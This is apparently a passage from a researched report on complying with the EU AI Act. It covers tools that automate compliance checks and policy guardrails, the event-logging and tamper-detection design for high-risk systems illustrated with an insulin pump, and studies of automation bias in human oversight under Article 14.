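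In a separate survey of 25 practitioners, average confidence about acting on requirements rose from 2.44 to 3.42 out of 5 after they read the tool's explanations. They also spotted more possible problems. But the explanations for the AI Act scored 4.94 for clarity and only 3.85 for correctness, and a clear but wrong explanation could make a developer more confident about building the wrong thing.

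In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) automate a later step, which is to work out what is missing after a company has answered a questionnaire about its system. Their tool uses fixed rules for clear answers and a language model for ambiguous ones. They tested it on 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems, in which a compliance specialist and an AI engineer had identified 37 gaps.

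| | Gaps found, of 37 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driouich and colleagues' tool | 32 | 8 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o with a few examples | 24 | 29 | 0.53 |

The tool scored 1.00 on log retention, where it only has to compare the stated period with six months. It scored 0.68 on whether operators have the information they need to oversee a system. Each of these scores is based on very few cases, because the 37 gaps are spread over 15 types. The most common error was to confuse a missing threshold with missing monitoring when an answer described both. The tool also depends entirely on what the company writes, so it cannot detect when a company wrongly reports that its stop button works.

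### Turning written policy into guardrails

Other tools turn a written policy directly into a guardrail. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) used language models to extract rules from the design documents of two in-house applications, one for human resources and one for security staff. Another model, prompted with these rules, then allows or blocks each input and output. For example, the human resources guardrail should allow a request to update an address but block a message containing the address itself.

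OpenAI's o1, the best model at extracting rules, found 53% of the rules that security engineers had identified for the human resources application, but only 19% for the other application. The engineers asked for small changes to both prompts before deployment. In tests with 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application, GPT-4o judged 70–73% of inputs and 68–71% of outputs correctly.

Kholkar and Ahuja call this "highly effective as a first-line defense". That claim is hard to assess because they do not report false positives and false negatives separately. The models date from 2024 and current ones would probably do better, but even a better judge cannot enforce a rule that the extraction step left out.

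Formal logic makes part of the process more reliable. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a policy into logical rules, which are used to check a chatbot's responses. *PolicyGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to documents, using a set of true/false questions for each rule. For Article 50(1), the questions might be whether a person is interacting with the system, whether the screen discloses that it is AI, and whether this is obvious anyway. If the answers are yes, no and no, the rule reports a violation. The logic will always combine the answers correctly, but something still has to answer the questions, and the last one requires judgement.

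The translation into logic can also go wrong. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which concerns rules for software agents, warns that a language model may omit a clause, add a rule with no basis in the text or misstate a condition. It recommends checking that every relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule. PolicyGuard's developers instead rewrite a compliant passage so that it breaks a rule, then check whether the system detects the violation. These checks work best together, because a test passage written for an existing rule can't show that another rule is missing.

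Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Executable Governance for AI*. Their tool records each rule's scope, conditions, exceptions and required evidence, and the rules it produced closely matched those people wrote from the same documents.

### The checklist objection

A lawyer might object that all these methods reduce legal judgement to a checklist, and Breaux and Antón's figures partly support this objection. Of the 1,894 constraints, 431 depend on what someone believes or decides, such as whether a patient is incapacitated or whether a disclosure would make someone safer. Of those 431, 231 need a legal decision, and 198 of these refer to other laws or charters without naming them. Ticking a box for such a constraint shows only that somebody gave an answer. Automation could make this worse if companies concentrate on what a tool checks well, such as retention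 periods. Driouich and colleagues themselves warn of over-reliance and "false assurance".

The best defence of a detailed list is that it shows where judgement is needed. Without one, the same 431 decisions would be scattered over 55 pages, and a programmer might make some of them without noticing. The company's experience supports this. When it compared its logs with Article 12 point by point, it found that they did not identify individual reviewers. The workshop relied much more on the developers' own judgement, and they put risk management in the "Money Pit".

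This reply works only if a qualified person makes the decisions that need judgement and someone checks what a language model treats as "obvious". A hospital's software, for instance, could ask a clinician to confirm an emergency before it releases restricted records, then log the clinician's name, the time and the rule that permits the disclosure. It should not release the records because it has inferred an emergency from the patient's file.

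## Event logging for high-risk AI systems in the EU

The small company's developers liked the logging duty best, but their new tool did not record everything that Article 12 of the AI Act can require. The article is short, and standards bodies and providers decide most of what a log should contain.

### What the Act requires

The European Union's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The system has to do the recording itself, so a nurse's handwritten notes about an insulin pump would not count. The log must capture events relevant to three purposes:

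- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification
- post-market monitoring, which is the provider's collection of data on how the system performs after sale
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system in use

The article lists minimum log contents only for face recognition and other systems that identify people remotely. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't specify any fields, not even a timestamp.

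It also requires only that the system be able to record events. On a literal reading, a system whose log is switched off still "allows for" recording. A careful provider would therefore write a stricter requirement, for example that logging is on by default, that only an administrator can turn it off, and that turning it off is itself logged.

Article 19 covers log storage by providers and Article 26(6) covers storage by deployers, as quoted in AESIA's (2025) guide to record-keeping. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

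Because the duty covers only logs "under their control", who must keep an insulin pump's log depends partly on where it is stored. If the pump uploads its log to the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer must keep it, and a hospital that holds its own copy must keep that copy. But a patient who uses a pump at home is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. If the log never leaves that pump's memory, perhaps nobody has a duty to keep it.

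The July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left all three articles unchanged. But it lets the Commission limit several duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in some regulated products if other product law gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products. Medical devices could be among them, so a pump manufacturer may have to wait to find out which logging rules apply.

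### What the draft standards add

The European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1 (CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*), defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. For example, if an insulin pump's sensor should send a glucose reading every five minutes, a missing reading is an event. The engineer has to program a timer to record it, because nothing arrives to trigger a log entry.

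This definition covers almost everything that happens in a computer, so the provider has to choose which events to log. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, divides the events to log into five classes. The examples here are illustrative.

| Class of event | Example for an insulin pump |
|---|---|
| Helps to analyse hazardous situations that may mean the system presents a risk | Glucose falls below 3.0 mmol/L after a dose |
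| Other events that help to analyse hazardous situations | The sensor reconnects after a gap |
| Possible substantial modification | A new model version starts calculating doses |
| Post-market monitoring | The model's predictions become less accurate over a month |
| Deployer's monitoring | A nurse overrides a dose |

Article 12 also requires traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records how a system functioned. The draft makes this something an assessor could check by requiring the log to give an authority or the provider enough information to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

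How much traceability a system needs depends on the harm it could cause. The provider answers a table of questions about each hazardous situation, and some answers add requirements. For example, if the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the log until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

Logs for some products may need to be kept for far longer than six months. Years of high blood glucose can damage a patient's eyes. Suppose a pump gives slightly too little insulin for a year, an eye examination finds the damage four years later, and doctors need another six months to trace the cause. A log from that year would have to be kept for up to five and a half years. The provider has to estimate such delays before the product goes on sale, often with little data.

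Another draft standard, the international ISO/IEC 24970, covers how to build the log. The November 2025 version, published by iTeh Standards, lists the possible parts of an entry: a timestamp, the source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. It groups the triggers for an entry into normal operation (such as an unusual input), automated monitoring (such as a drop in the model's performance) and human oversight (such as a manual intervention). VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) adds that the log should show how the system responded to an error, such as by retrying, switching to a fallback or alerting someone.

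Risk determines which events the system detects, which of those count as relevant and which it logs. This is sensible, but if the risk analysis misses a hazard, the log will probably lack evidence of it. The introduction to the draft acknowledges that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". The European draft has a clause on continually reassessing the choice of events.

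The international draft recommends timestamps but does not require them, though a provider who uses them must justify their accuracy. It does not require a particular data format either, and only gives an example in an annex. BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for a European standard, went further and envisaged a machine-readable format that assessors and authorities could share. Without a shared format, an authority comparing two manufacturers' pumps may first have to convert their logs.

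The same proposal discussed whether systems should send their logs to assessors in real time. Commission observers suggested that a "blackbox" might be enough in some situations, with data retrieved only when needed. Article 12 requires roughly this, so nobody has to read a log until something has gone wrong.

According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act and has the annex needed for a presumption of conformity. By June 2026 ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. The ballot on the European draft was to last 12 weeks from 28 May, so until about 20 August, according to Serbia's standards institute (ISS, 2026). Neither draft had become a harmonised standard by late October.

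CEN plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes three months to cite it, as it did with the quality management standard, providers of stand-alone systems will have about three months before their duties begin in December. The wording may not change much before then, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the final vote after a positive ballot, in which case the committee deals with comments in the next version.

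### One record from an insulin pump

AESIA's non-binding guide uses an AI system for insulin delivery as one of its examples. The record below has the seven fields the guide suggests for this system and four from its general list: the record number, the source of the entry, the model version and the source of the input data. The values are invented, and the last column matches each field to the purposes in Article 12.

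| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213 | All three |
| Logged by | Pump P-7F3 | Post-market monitoring |
| Date and time | 14 September 2028, 03:10:22, UTC+2 | All three |
| Model version and settings | 4.2.1, target 6.0 mmol/L | Identifying modifications; post-market monitoring |
| Glucose before dose | 4.4 mmol/L, falling | Identifying risks |
| Source of reading | Sensor S-2, 40 seconds earlier | Identifying risks |
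| Insulin given | Rapid-acting, 1.8 units | Identifying risks; deployer's monitoring |
| Glucose after dose | 2.8 mmol/L at 04:10 | Identifying risks; post-market monitoring |
| Alerts | Low glucose at 03:52, no response | Deployer's monitoring |
| Other medicines | None reported | Identifying risks |
| Other events | Clinician C-12 raised the dose limit from 1.5 to 2.0 units on 13 September | Deployer's monitoring |

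An investigator can see from this that the pump gave insulin when the patient's glucose was already below the target and falling. The reading was fresh, so a delayed signal is an unlikely cause. The clinician's change made the dose larger, but the pump could still have given 1.5 units under the old limit. The model's decision to give any insulin therefore deserves more attention than the new limit.

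The table includes the glucose level at 04:10, which is not yet known at 03:10. The pump could fill in that field later, but its software would then need permission to edit old records and could alter data already logged. A safer design adds the later reading and the alert as new entries that refer back to record 48,213. The international draft requires such links between entries where they are necessary to manage risk and technically feasible.

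In AESIA's field for the amount of insulin given, the pump should record both the amount the software ordered and the amount the pump's sensors indicate it delivered. If the tube is blocked, the software may order 1.8 units while the patient receives none, and an investigator who sees only the amount ordered would look for the fault in the wrong place.

### Detecting altered records

After an accident, the manufacturer may be the only party with a full copy of the log, and it has a reason to alter that copy. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, expects records to be accurate, complete and free of unauthorised changes, but lets the provider choose the method. Access controls stop most people from changing the log, and a hash chain helps detect changes made by those who have access.

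A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code, called a hash. The same record always produces the same hash, and with a good function even a tiny change produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, the calculation for each record also includes the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash of record i. The first record uses an agreed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

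A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the dose in tenths of a unit and keeps the last three digits. In this example, the starting value is 500 and the log contains doses of 1.2, 3.0 and 0.8 units. The first calculation is 31 × 500 + 12 = 15,512, so the first hash is 512. Someone later changes the second dose from 3.0 to 1.0 units to hide an overdose.

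| Record | Original dose | Original hash | Dose after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 512 | 1.2 | 512 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 902 | 1.0 | 882 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 970 | 0.8 | 350 |

If the forger changes only the dose, an auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 882, while the log still contains 902. If the forger also replaces 902 with 882, the third record no longer matches, because its hash should now be 350. The forger has to recalculate every hash from the altered record to the end of the log.

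A computer can do that in moments, and the result is a consistent false log that ends in 350. Only someone who knows that the original ended in 970 can detect the change. The pump should therefore regularly send its latest hash to a party that the manufacturer doesn't control, such as the hospital or a timestamping service. If it does so every hour, a forger can secretly rewrite at most the last hour of records. The outside copy also makes it possible to detect whether someone has cut records off the end. A draft by ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, follows a similar principle for a different kind of product, with logs in write-only storage outside the system that produces them.

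Anyone could forge a record hashed with the toy function, because it is easy to find another dose with the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find another input with the same hash.

A hash chain cannot show that an event was never recorded. If a software fault lets the pump deliver a dose without creating an entry, the chain remains unbroken. The chain also cannot show whether a sensor reading was correct when it was recorded. Engineers need other evidence to find missing entries. A pump can write a short entry every five minutes, so that a gap in the log is easy to notice. It can also compare the logged doses with the amount left in the reservoir. If the reservoir held 300 units and the log shows doses totalling 212, 88 should be left. If only 80 remain, eight units have leaked or left the pump without an entry.

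To check one record against the latest hash, an auditor must work through every later record, which is slow in a large log. A Merkle tree is faster. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To show that a record belongs to the log, the provider supplies it with one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, which is only 20 hashes for about a million records. A hospital could check one patient's record this way without seeing anyone else's. A copy of the root must still be kept elsewhere, and the log will still lack any events that nobody recorded.

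### Retention and data protection

The insulin log consists largely of health data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as necessary. It also gives people the right to see their data and, in many cases, to have it erased. An investigator, by contrast, would prefer a complete log that is never deleted.

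The AI Act gives data protection law priority. The six-month minimum applies unless other law provides otherwise, "in particular" data protection law, and the amended Article 2(7) confirms that the Act does not affect the GDPR. This priority matters less during the first six months, because the GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data that an organisation needs to meet a legal obligation. A manufacturer will probably refuse a patient's request to delete last week's doses, for example. Later cases are harder because the manufacturer relies on its own estimate of how long a harm might stay hidden. It should record its reasons for that estimate for each data field, since a dose may be worth keeping for five years even if the patient's diet notes are not.

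Pseudonyms solve part of the problem. The log identifies each pump or patient only by a code, and a separate table with tighter access links the codes to names. The log entries are still personal data as long as someone can make the link, but an engineer looking for a software fault never needs to see a name. The table also makes it easier to answer a patient who asks for a copy of their data.

If a record in a hash chain is deleted, an auditor can no longer recalculate its hash. Software usually avoids this problem by storing the contents outside the chain. It hashes each record's contents together with a long random number and puts only this hash in the chain. When the retention period ends, it deletes the contents and the random number, and the chain remains intact. Without the random number, if a record held only a dose between 0 and 25 units, in steps of 0.1, anyone could hash all 251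 possible values to find the deleted one.

Another option is to encrypt each patient's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when the entries are due for deletion. This also makes the copies in old backups unreadable, as long as nobody has backed up the key with them.

Checks for discrimination can also require data that the GDPR protects especially strictly. AESIA's example of an AI system for staff promotions includes an alert if people of one gender or ethnicity are promoted unusually often, which requires data on ethnicity. The European Union's amendment allows providers and deployers to use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. For high-risk systems, they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It is therefore safer to store it separately from the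 main log, which must be kept for at least six months.

AESIA expects someone to authorise and document every deletion of records, and nobody may delete records involved in legal proceedings without permission. The guide also suggests recording who opened a log, with what level of permission, from where and when. This access log contains personal data about staff and needs its own retention period.

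### Testing a log

An engineer can test whether the log captures an event by causing it in a test system. For the pump, the engineer would simulate a low glucose reading, change the dose limit, install a new model version and disconnect the sensor. After each step, an automatic test checks for exactly one entry with the right time, source and values. Awkward conditions deserve the most attention, such as a power cut halfway through an entry or the change to winter time, when the same hour occurs twice. The international draft requires providers to document how the system handles failures such as a full log memory. A test should confirm whether the pump then overwrites its oldest entries or stops recording.

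These tests show that entries exist, but a log can pass all of them and still be useless to an investigator. To check whether the log is useful, the provider can stage an incident and give only the log to someone who did not build the system. That person tries to answer questions such as which version was running, why the pump gave the dose and whether anyone responded to the alert. The testers know what happened, so they can mark the answers. A wrong answer is worse than "the log doesn't show this", because it means the log is misleading.

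The log must keep records for the full retention period and then delete the data completely, and both requirements need testing. A test can create an expired record for an invented patient, run the deletion job and search the main store, the copies and the backups for that patient. It should also confirm that the job logged the deletion, that the hash chain still passes its check and that a record under a legal hold is still there. The tester can also alter one record in a copy of the log and check that the verification software detects the change.

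### Whether a complete log answers the legal question

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a complete, unaltered log can still fail to answer the yes-or-no questions a court or regulator needs settled about particular events. To answer them, Janssen says, a record must show both which legal category an event belongs to, for example that a file contained protected data, and the relevant relation between events, for example that one message drew on one file.

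Janssen's main example involves two software agents in the same firm. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a planned deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. A log shows that the first agent read a document and the second sent a message, both with permission. The legal question is whether information from the document reached the traders. The log is not enough to settle this unless it also records where the message's contents came from.

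The insulin record has a similar gap. A court might ask whether anyone could have intervened before the patient's glucose became dangerously low. The record shows an alert at 03:52 and no response. It doesn't show whether the alarm was loud enough to wake the patient, whether a nurse also received it, or whether either of them could still have prevented harm. The pump would have to record who received the alert, when, and what controls they had at that moment, because more entries of the same kind would not answer the court's question.

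On one reading, Article 12 requires a system to record events and leaves investigators and courts to draw conclusions from them. Janssen's report largely accepts this and concedes that the article does not prescribe a structure for the records. It relies more on Article 14, which requires human oversight. If a provider's records cannot show that a person was able to intervene, they are not evidence that oversight was possible.

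A bare list of events may not be enough. Article 12 ties the log to three purposes, and under the draft European standard, the log should show that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log without the model version could not establish the first of these, however many events it recorded. But neither text requires a log to contain everything an injured patient's lawyer might ask about.

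A weakness of Janssen's proof is that it starts from a log containing only actions, times and permissions, and then shows that such a log lacks other information, which is true almost by definition. Janssen acknowledges that the point may be trivial if real logs contain more, and proposes an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one with a plain log, one with added information about where data came from, and one with the legal categories as well. The argument would fail if the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations between events. Janssen has not yet reported any results.

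There is also little evidence from practice in 2025 and 2026. The logging duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority has yet had to investigate an accident using a log that Article 12 required. The nearest thing to a trial is the small company's tracing tool, which helped its engineers find faults, but an auditor could not have used it to find out who had checked a result.

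## Human oversight of high-risk AI systems in the EU

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight and concerns the people who check a system's results. Experiments on whether these people notice wrong results should make any provider cautious.

### The five abilities

AESIA (2025) illustrates Article 14 with an invented system that helps a public authority award aid to families. The system predicts which families are at risk of social exclusion and proposes an amount for each. An official then reviews each application and sets the final amount. Article 14(4) lists five things the official must be able to do. Most of the features and failures in this table are illustrative.

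| Ability | Feature in the benefits system | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | A list of known weak spots and a weekly accuracy chart | The official doesn't know that proposals for self-employed parents are often wrong |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training with deliberate mistakes | The official knows the term but still approves an absurd amount |
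| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Reasons in plain language, and the changes that would alter the amount | The official reads a risk score of 0.7 as "70% of the full award" |
| (d) Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | An amount field that the official can edit | Accepting takes one click, while changing the amount takes a written justification |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop button and a manual queue | Stopping the system also stops payments to families who already receive aid |

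A careful authority can easily build the failure in row (d) by accident, because it wants reasons when an official departs from the proposal. One solution is to ask for a short reason whether the official accepts the proposal or departs from it, so that accepting does not take less effort.

The system has to provide these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 14(2), oversight particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A provider therefore can't rely on the official overseeing the system to make up for a poor model.

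### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Article 14(3) allows two kinds of oversight measure, alone or together. The provider builds the first kind into the system before sale, where technically feasible, and identifies the second kind for the deployer to carry out. In the benefits system, the provider would build the explanations, the editable amount and the stop button. It might also specify that no official should handle more than 60 applications a day, but only the authority can follow that instruction because it decides how many officials to employ.

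Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, although several of its likely causes, such as workload and tiredness, arise in the deployer's workplace. They argue that deployers should also have to make overseers aware of the bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. This reading is reasonable, but no court has tested it.

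AESIA also leaves the deployer to decide how much the system may do alone. A person can validate each action before it takes effect ("human in the loop"), or the system can act and a person can reverse the action later ("human on the loop"). AESIA usually recommends the first for high-risk uses and is reluctant about the second, because harm to someone's rights may be difficult to undo. For example, a family wrongly refused aid may lose its home before an official reviews the refusal.

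### The functions in the draft standard

The European draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, belongs to the same series as the draft on logging. The German edition of CEN's text appeared on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October. The full draft costs at least €105.20, and only its table of contents is free. The headings show which functions the draft covers but not the requirements for them, so the examples here are illustrative.

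The contents list of CEN's draft starts with risk scenarios, followed by a "reaction timeframe" for human intervention. If the authority sends out payments at 6 p.m. on Fridays and an alert arrives at 5:50, the official has ten minutes to act. Some systems leave no time to intervene, as happened at Knight Capital, and the draft has a clause on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

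The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories:

| Category | Example for the benefits system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | An official re-examines 200 closed cases each month | The harm may already have happened |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The system holds any proposal 40% below a family's previous award until an official decides | It misses errors that trigger no alert |
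| Continuous monitoring | An official watches the refusal rate and pauses the system if it doubles | Attention fades over a long shift |

Retrospective review is close to the "on the loop" arrangement that AESIA discourages for high-risk uses. A provider could also have officials approve each case, and use the monthly sample to check both the officials and the system.

Another clause covers overload. An official who has 120 applications a day and works seven and a half hours has 3 minutes and 45 seconds for each, without breaks. If a proper check takes eight minutes, she can do 56 a day. The authority therefore needs more officials or fewer cases, because no interface will enable her to check all 120 properly.

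The draft also has separate clauses for four kinds of intervention. Suppose the system proposes €420 a month for a family. These functions affect different data, so an engineer has to build and test each one separately:

- **Disregard:** the official decides from the file alone, and the software lets her finish without responding to the proposal.
- **Override:** she replaces €420 with €560. The log keeps both figures.
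- **Reverse:** three months later she finds that an approved €420 was too low. The software has to correct the award, calculate the back payment and notify the payment system.
- **Safe state:** the system stops making proposals and sends new applications to a manual queue, while existing payments continue.

### The forced error mode

AESIA expects the benefits system to record both its proposal and the official's final decision. From these records the authority can calculate how often officials override the system, but a low rate, such as 3%, may mean either that the system is very good or that the officials are inattentive. To tell the difference, the authority needs some cases where it already knows that the proposal is wrong.

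AESIA describes a forced error mode, a setting the provider builds to make the system produce some wrong outputs. The authority uses it before launch, and later for training, to see how officials respond. In AESIA's example, the system proposes a range of aid that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official must spot the mistake, mark it as an error and enter the correct range.

The guide restricts the mode to test environments, because a mistake planted in the live system could turn into a real one. It does not specify a pass mark or how many mistakes to plant. The mode is optional, since the guide says only that a system "may" include it.

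### Whether overseers catch errors

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better when the person was stronger than the AI, and worse when the AI was stronger.

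An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers newer, generative AI. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, with AI agents doing most of the searching and data extraction. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they trailed whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison.

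These averages do not settle whether oversight is worthwhile. Most people in such experiments are using AI to do a task, whereas the oversight required by Article 14 is meant to prevent harm. An official who slightly lowers the system's average accuracy could still be useful if she catches the few proposals that would leave a family destitute. Experiments that deliberately include wrong advice test more directly whether people catch such errors.

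*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, held in Pakistan in mid-2025. In it, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the cases with flawed recommendations was about 28 points.

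All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. That is probably more training than most benefits officials will receive. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, but the training clearly did not fully protect the doctors.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The ratings gave doctors a reason to doubt a particular answer, which general training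 can't do. But this approach moves some of the oversight to other AI models, and a mistake that all the models share could get a green light.

Explanations can have a less welcome effect. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then see an AI system's answer with its sources and revise their own if they wished. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. In 48 of those decisions, the physician had been right and the system was wrong:

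| Physician's view of the system's sources | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|
| No source supported the wrong answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one source supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so a physician who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have been more likely to see support for it. The result is still a problem for Article 14 because a feature that helps overseers interpret an output, as row (c) requires, may also make them trust a wrong one. Leaving out the explanations would not solve this, since people gained more from AI that provided explanations in the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, although that analysis was exploratory.

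Oversight can fail in ways other than over-reliance. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. One group had no AI, one had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its AI might lead them to discriminate.

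The warning seems to have had little effect, since participants followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the generic AI, they favoured men and discriminated against Italian applicants. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained.

Gaudeul and colleagues attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, more than to automation bias. Participants chose the applicant with a clearly better AI grade only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Their own preferences influenced their choices throughout. A warning to trust the system less would not correct those preferences, and with the fair AI it might make the outcome worse. In interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and put their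 company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

How well people correct an AI's error may also depend on the error's direction. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with deliberately wrong scores. When a score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as coming from AI rather than a person. If benefits officials behave the same way, they will be weakest at correcting proposals that are too low, which do families the most harm.

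### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

Article 14(4)(b) requires that the system enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not require anyone to reduce that bias. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of giving notice. A line at the bottom of the screen, such as "AI can make mistakes", would then be enough, though it is far less than the doctors in Pakistan had received.

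Laux and Ruschemeier reject this minimal reading. They argue that because Article 14(1) requires effective oversight, a measure to raise awareness must actually work. An authority could then treat automation bias as evidence that the provider had failed to meet the requirement, which can lead to a substantial fine.

The authority would still have to prove that bias occurred, and one bad decision is weak evidence. If an official approves €150 for a family that should receive €500, she may have relied on the system, misread the file or made a bad judgement. Showing bias usually requires data on many decisions, and re-enacting an office's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities to depend on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions and the records. A log that shows 80 approvals in 20 minutes, or 15 seconds each, would be strong evidence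 that nobody was reading the files.

Asking overseers how much they trust the system would be a poor substitute for measuring how often they accept its errors. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mainly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

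There may also be no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier use the example of a hiring tool whose provider treats selection as fair if each group's rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects 40% of the men and 30% of the women, a ratio of 75%, so it fails the provider's test. But if that means four of ten men and three of ten women, an overseer might reasonably see no unfairness. EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio, so the 80% threshold does not bind the overseer. If she accepts the tool's selection, it is hard to say whether she showed bias or good judgement.

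A duty that names only automation bias can also lead providers to overcorrect. A system that constantly warns that its output may be wrong would satisfy the wording, but its overseers might start rejecting correct proposals. Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. They doubt that legislators or standards bodies will require an experiment for every high-risk system. The draft standard may partly address this, since it has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it, but its headings don't show whether the test has a pass mark.

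### The argument that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 such policies. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms, and Green argues that the evidence mostly shows they can't. Requiring oversight then does harm, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial system and reassure the public that a person has the final say. When the system fails, an official who had little chance of preventing the failure is blamed, while the agency and the vendor escape blame.

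*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a government's public register of algorithms, where the entry for a tool called Avola emphasizes that caseworkers make the decisions. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance" because caseworkers may see the tool as objective or feel pressure to accept its results.

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan.

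Supporters of Article 14 can reply that the quality of oversight varies and that designers can improve it. According to the framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. The trial with traffic lights improved the first two. The physicians in the dermatology study rejected 92% of the wrong answers for which they saw no support. Green's claim about human ability is therefore too strong if it means people can never oversee these systems well.

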